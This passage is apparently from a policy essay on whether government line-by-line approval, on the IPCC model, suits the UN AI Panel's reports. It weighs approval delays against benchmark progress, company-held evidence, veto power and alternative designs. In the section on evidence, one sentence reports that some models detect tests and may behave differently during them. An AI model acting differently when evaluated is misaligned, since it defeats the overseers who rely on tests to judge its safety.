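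Pouget and colleagues also would not copy the UN's radiation committee, which involves governments less, because radiation science changes slowly, the committee does not assess the technology's economic benefits, and only 31 countries belong to it. AI changes quickly, and a great deal of money and national power depends on it. The ozone panels also had an easier subject, so neither precedent settles whether governments would use unapproved findings on AI. The two existing AI assessments are now trying to do without government approval.

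Line-by-line approval cannot win the support of a government that does not take part. The United States backed neither the UN AI Panel nor the 2026 Safety Report. A right to block the text might have given it a reason to take part, but it stopped attending IPCC meetings even though it had that right there.

### Six months between the evidence and the summary

IPCC authors may assess only papers that journals have accepted by a fixed date. For the physical-science volume of the last assessment, AR6, that date was 31 January 2021. Governments finished approving the summary 187 days later, on 6 August, and the IPCC published it on 9 August. The gap was nearly as long for the other two volumes. The table takes the cut-off dates from the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021). The dates when final drafts were due to go to governments come from the IPCC (2021) timetable for the volume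 on impacts and the IPCC's matching timetable for the volume on cutting emissions. The launch dates of those two volumes come from the Climate Service Center's *IPCC AR6 made easy* (2023).

| AR6 volume | Literature cut-off | Final draft to governments | Publication | Days from cut-off to publication | Days after the draft went to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 31 January 2021 | 4 May 2021 | 9 August 2021 | 190 | 97 |
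| Impacts and adaptation | 1 September 2021 | 1 October 2021 | 28 February 2022 | 180 | 150 |
| Cutting emissions | 11 October 2021 | 29 November 2021 | 4 April 2022 | 175 | 126 |

Governments' part of the process therefore took between half and five-sixths of the gap. The pandemic delayed the physical-science volume but did not lengthen this stage. An earlier timetable in the IPCC's *Summary of the Changes to the AR6 Schedule* (2022) allowed 132 days from the start of the governments' final review to the end of the approval session, but this stage took 94.

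Shortening the approval session would save little time. According to IISD (2021), about 300 delegates approved the physical-science summary online in 11 meeting days. Most of the 94 days went to written comments and revising the text in response.

Such a gap could leave the test scores in a report on AI out of date. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. At that average pace, a score that was correct at the cut-off would be about 14 points too low when governments approved the report 187 days later. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose even faster, from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026.

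Test scores are an uneven guide to progress because they stop rising once models answer nearly every question. The Panel's preliminary report also contains a steadier measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Since October 2024 that length has doubled about every 4.6 months, which is about 2.5-fold growth in 187 days. If the physical-science volume had been published as soon as its final draft was ready, 93 days after the cut-off, the growth would have been about 1.6-fold. A report on AI would be somewhat out of date when its final draft was ready, and much more so after waiting for governments to approve it.

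Reports that authors control also take time. According to Bengio and colleagues, planning for the 2026 Safety Report began in February 2025, a year before publication. The UN AI Panel's preliminary report came out within months of the newest test scores it cites, but it had no outside review.

A six-month delay would do little harm to findings that change slowly, such as each country's share of the world's AI computing power, the number of languages that AI systems handle well, and the lack of independent testing. But a summary of what the newest models can do might already be out of date when it was published, and so mislead its readers. Approval could make this worse, because a government that opposed new rules could quote an agreed but outdated figure against newer evidence, and the agreed figure would have more authority.

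The sum also holds only if governments keep to the calendar, which they have not done for the IPCC's current round of reports. An annual AI summary would require them to review and approve a text every year. According to an IPCC press release, its authors answered 51,387 comments from experts and 42 governments on the second draft of the physical-science volume, which means about 150 other governments sent none.

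### Evidence that authors cannot show

After the 2021 approval session, one participant wrote that the authors had "the last word on every sentence", according to AFP (2021). They could defend their sentences because the chapters were based mostly on published research, which any delegation's scientists could read.

Much of the best evidence on AI is not public. Companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Some leading developers now restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds, but nobody outside the companies checks those thresholds against a common standard. Even published results are open to dispute, because some models can detect tests and may behave differently during them. According to Pouget and colleagues, researchers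 often publish important AI work without peer review because the field moves so fast.

This secrecy would make it easier to weaken a finding in an approval session than to strengthen one. If a delegate wanted to add that a company's unpublished tests had shown its model to be safe, the authors could refuse because nothing in the chapters supported the claim. But if the delegate asked them to weaken a warning because outsiders could not know how the model behaved, they would find it harder to refuse, since the delegate would be right about what outsiders knew. The companies that have the evidence would decide how much of it to release.

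Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, such as government AI safety institutes, could collect company data and then filter, combine and anonymise it before publication. This would give report authors better evidence while protecting companies' secrets. But delegates would have to trust the intermediary's account of data they could not see, and governments that distrusted the country running the institute could reasonably object.

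Consensus also suits some kinds of evidence better than others. Bommasani reports that researchers have criticised the IPCC's search for agreement for favouring expected outcomes with numbers attached and playing down extreme possibilities. He notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Pouget and colleagues likewise expect political pressure to be strongest when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios. Passages on losing control of advanced systems would be among the hardest to keep in a summary that needed every government's agreement.

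### One sentence in an approval session

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contains this sentence: "Safety evaluation methodologies are currently designed largely by the companies being evaluated." The government requests in the following table are hypothetical. Governments had no opportunity to amend the report.

| Who might ask (hypothetical) | Requested change | What the authors could answer |
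|---|---|---|
| A state that hosts AI companies | Replace "largely" with "in some cases" | The report gives no count of who designs the tests, so "largely" would be hard to defend |
| A state that hosts AI companies | Add "with growing participation by public institutes" | Several governments have set up such institutes, though the Panel calls independent assessment "embryonic" |
| A state whose companies release their models for anyone to download | Limit the sentence to models that companies keep private | Outsiders can test a downloadable model more freely, but its developer may still have designed the main tests |
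| A state without a leading AI company | Say that these companies are in a handful of countries | The Panel's own figures support this |
| A state without a leading AI company | Add that most governments lack the expertise to check the results | The Panel says much the same elsewhere |
| A state without a leading AI company | Add that the tests cover few languages | The Panel says this too |

The authors could reject the first request if they had the evidence, but the paragraph cites only one source, the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Since Yoshua Bengio helps lead both assessments, a delegate could reasonably ask for an independent source. Like India's request in 2006 for a reference on the Himalayan glaciers, this would be useful, and it might push the authors to count who designs the tests.

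The authors would have little reason to refuse most of the other requests, because they are accurate. A likely compromise, also hypothetical, would be: "Developers currently design many safety evaluation methodologies, with growing participation by public institutes, while most governments lack the expertise to check the results." The authors could defend every part of this sentence, and both groups of states would have won something. But the original point, that companies design the tests of their own products, would have been lost when the delegates combined their additions, without anyone having to dispute it.

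The table is based on the assumption that governments defend the companies they host, but some might not. Britain hosts Google DeepMind but also funds an institute that tests AI models, so its delegates might want to keep the original wording. A host government that wanted to regulate its companies could ask for a stronger sentence. The outcome would depend on whether someone at the meeting defended the draft, as nineteen governments did for the IPCC's statement on carbon dioxide in Interlaken.

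### Who could block, and who could influence the authors

The fifth claim, that no small group has both the strongest interest and the power to block, was never true of climate change. Saudi Arabia has a strong interest in what the IPCC says about fossil fuels and, like any other member, can hold up a summary. Governments still approve summaries, so approval is possible even when a few states have both a strong interest and the power to block.

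The AI industry is much more concentrated, however. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Institutions in those two countries produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025. Companies there also have most of the data on how the leading models behave, whereas oil exporters never controlled the world's temperature records. The US and Chinese governments would be negotiating a text about evidence that other delegations could not check.

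Many other countries depend on AI services from these two. The Panel mentions the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support", meaning access to the computers that run AI. A delegate whose government feared losing that access might not object to a change that an AI power wanted, and under consensus a silent government counts as agreeing. The same rule also gives small countries some protection, because a powerful state could not impose wording if any other government objected. The right to approve might be one of the few means of influence for a country with no AI industry, which helps explain why developing countries wanted a link between governments and the Panel.

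The risk that line-by-line approval poses to a finding depends on whom the finding embarrasses. The preliminary report cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter control of the media more favourably. It also describes how AI lets governments monitor whole populations. If every government had been required to agree on the text, they would probably have cut both passages or made them vaguer, for the same reason that negotiators in Berlin cut the section on their own treaties. Findings about companies would be more likely to survive, because most countries host no leading AI company, though the few that do could still object.

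When authors control the text, governments cannot remove findings about themselves, but companies may influence authors who work for them, used to work for them or need their data. Author control can also concentrate power. Pouget and colleagues point out that the British government alone set the procedures for the first Safety Report and gave the chair full editorial control. If the chair had been careless or partisan, no other government could have corrected the text.

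Author control does not remove diplomatic caution either. The preliminary report describes cloned audio of "a sitting Head of State" that urged people not to vote in a primary election, but it does not name the country. It also discusses a presidential election that a court annulled because of digital interference, but it names Romania only in a footnote. No government had to ask for this caution, which may simply reflect UN drafting habits.

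Company influence is probably easier to limit than a government veto. A panel can publish its members' interests, restrict how many of them work for AI companies, and require authors to disclose when a finding relies on a developer's own tests. Removing a veto is much harder, because every government that has it would have to agree to give it up. In 2010 the InterAcademy review suggested possible ways to loosen line-by-line approval, and the IPCC's member governments adopted none of them.

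### Amendment by two-thirds

One proposal is meant to keep governments involved without giving any of them a veto. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) wrote *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* for the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative while governments were negotiating the panel. They proposed an advisory council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly for three years. Each region would have three or four seats, and the remaining seats would be open to any country. By custom, the council would include the leading AI countries.

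A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write an annual report, and its text would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 of its 40 members, voted to change it. Any council member could add a footnote recording its dissent. The council would aim to approve the whole report by consensus but could do so with 27 votes. Morse and colleagues chose this design partly because a one-year cycle leaves no time for the IPCC's kind of negotiation.

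This would remove the single-country veto. Two AI powers that disliked the sentence on safety tests could add footnotes, but they would need 25 allies to weaken it. States without leading AI companies could more easily collect 27 votes for their additions, so most of the pressure on the text would come from them. Readers would see who had dissented, as they did when Saudi Arabia and Kuwait got their footnote in Madrid.

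A serious weakness of the proposal is that 27 governments could overrule the experts, and Morse and colleagues do not require amendments to agree with the evidence. IPCC authors, by contrast, can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters, at least by custom. Under the proposal, a large majority could add a false statement to the report, or remove a true one that embarrassed most governments, such as a finding about state surveillance. Giving the experts a right to reject unsupported changes would prevent the false additions but not the removals.

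The 153 UN members outside the council would also have no vote, and a government that lost a vote could disown the report. Morse and colleagues accept much of this risk in return for speed. They also note that the boards of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization work with 35 and 36 members, although those boards oversee technical rules more often than they edit scientific findings.

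The proposal would bar people with current ties to governments or companies from the expert committee. Companies would give their views through their own advisory council. Each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include at most three members with industry ties. The actual UN AI Panel has no overall limit on such members.

### A slow report beside a fast one

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could be quick, expert, inclusive and acceptable to governments all at once. They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of the most advanced systems, and governments would do little more than endorse its questions.

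This division suits the pace of AI research, since governments could take years over findings that change slowly while scientists kept up with the newest models. Pouget and colleagues also warned against tying the two together too closely, because a fast report that had to wait for the UN or match its conclusions would lose the advantages of being separate. They suggested looser links, such as shared advisers, joint events, and a formal request from the UN for the yearly findings.

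Finding a host for the fast report was harder. They rated the OECD strong on competence but weaker on global reach, because most of its 38 members are wealthy countries. The network of government AI safety institutes was even less inclusive, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation, had less secure funding. They thought Britain might have to keep hosting the report in the meantime, which it did.

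Governments created only one kind of report. The UN AI Panel's report covers the broad range of subjects that Pouget and colleagues had in mind for the slow report, but independent experts write it every year. Pouget and colleagues had advised against this, fearing that scientists working under the UN would water down the discussion of AI's risks and still not gain the legitimacy that governments' participation brings. So far the discussion of risks has not been watered down, and critics of the preliminary report thought that it gave catastrophic risks too much space. The concern about legitimacy is harder to dismiss after the United States voted against the Panel, though the US government might have opposed any UN body on AI.

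Governments could add the missing slow report when they review the Panel's mandate in 2027. It might stall, as the IPCC's timetable has, but the fast reports would keep appearing, so governments would still have information even if they couldn't agree on a text. The greater danger is that a government could respond to each new finding by saying it would wait for the approved version. Pouget and colleagues themselves doubt that the IPCC model would transfer fully, noting that later bodies have not matched the IPCC's influence and that governments increasingly deadlock in organisations of this kind.

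### Consensus among scientists

Bommasani would leave governments out and have researchers work out their own agreement. He thinks the Safety Report gathers the evidence well, but when he wrote, he thought AI policy had no established process for the separate task of finding out what experts can agree on. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to take on that task. It could start with a standing working group, a track for papers that try to settle disputes, and public debates with surveys of researchers' opinions before and after.

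He suggests that researchers try to agree on two subjects that laws already depend on. The first is which tests of AI models are reliable and what they cost to run. The second is how to decide which models a law should cover. The Biden administration used the amount of computing power that went into training a model, but experts dispute whether that is a good sign of risk. Agreement on testing would fix the problem described in the Panel's sentence, because companies would no longer be the main designers of the methods. Governments could not fix it by editing the sentence, whether they decided by majority or by consensus.

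Bommasani expects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years, while others consider it an ordinary technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed, and that people who rank the risks differently can still agree on how to measure them. His reply is plausible for testing methods but less so for forecasts.

He also acknowledges that the AI industry helps to fund NeurIPS, has a place in its leadership and sends many of its attendees. He believes the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But the rules for reviewing work by keeping reviewers away from their colleagues' papers, so they would not help much if a large part of the field had the same interest in a finding. Governments would also have no part in the result, so a minister could ignore it as easily as any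 other expert opinion. He thinks parallel efforts could harm consensus by splitting the field, whereas Pouget and colleagues think that several are necessary.

### Balance without approval

Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, thinks the UN AI Panel could fail in two ways. Its findings will lose scientific credibility if governments interfere too much, and policymakers will consider them irrelevant if the Panel cuts itself off from governments. He also thinks no comparable body exists to replace the Panel if it fails to gain authority.

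He does not ask for governments to approve the text. He wants the Panel to gain political legitimacy by being open about how it chooses its procedures, being demonstrably independent, and representing diverse views in its reports. He thinks it also needs rigorous ways of selecting evidence and reviewing drafts to be scientifically credible. He expects the decisions the Panel makes before its first full annual report, due in 2027, to determine whether it succeeds.

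The Panel could meet these conditions and still ask governments for written comments, which it did not do for its preliminary report. The IPCC says governments had 47 days to comment on the final draft of its physical-science summary, half the total time for comments and approval. At the pace METR has measured since October 2024, the tasks that AI agents can complete get about a quarter longer in 47 days. The Panel could set a shorter comment period, and it could reject any comment as long as it published the comment and its reasons.
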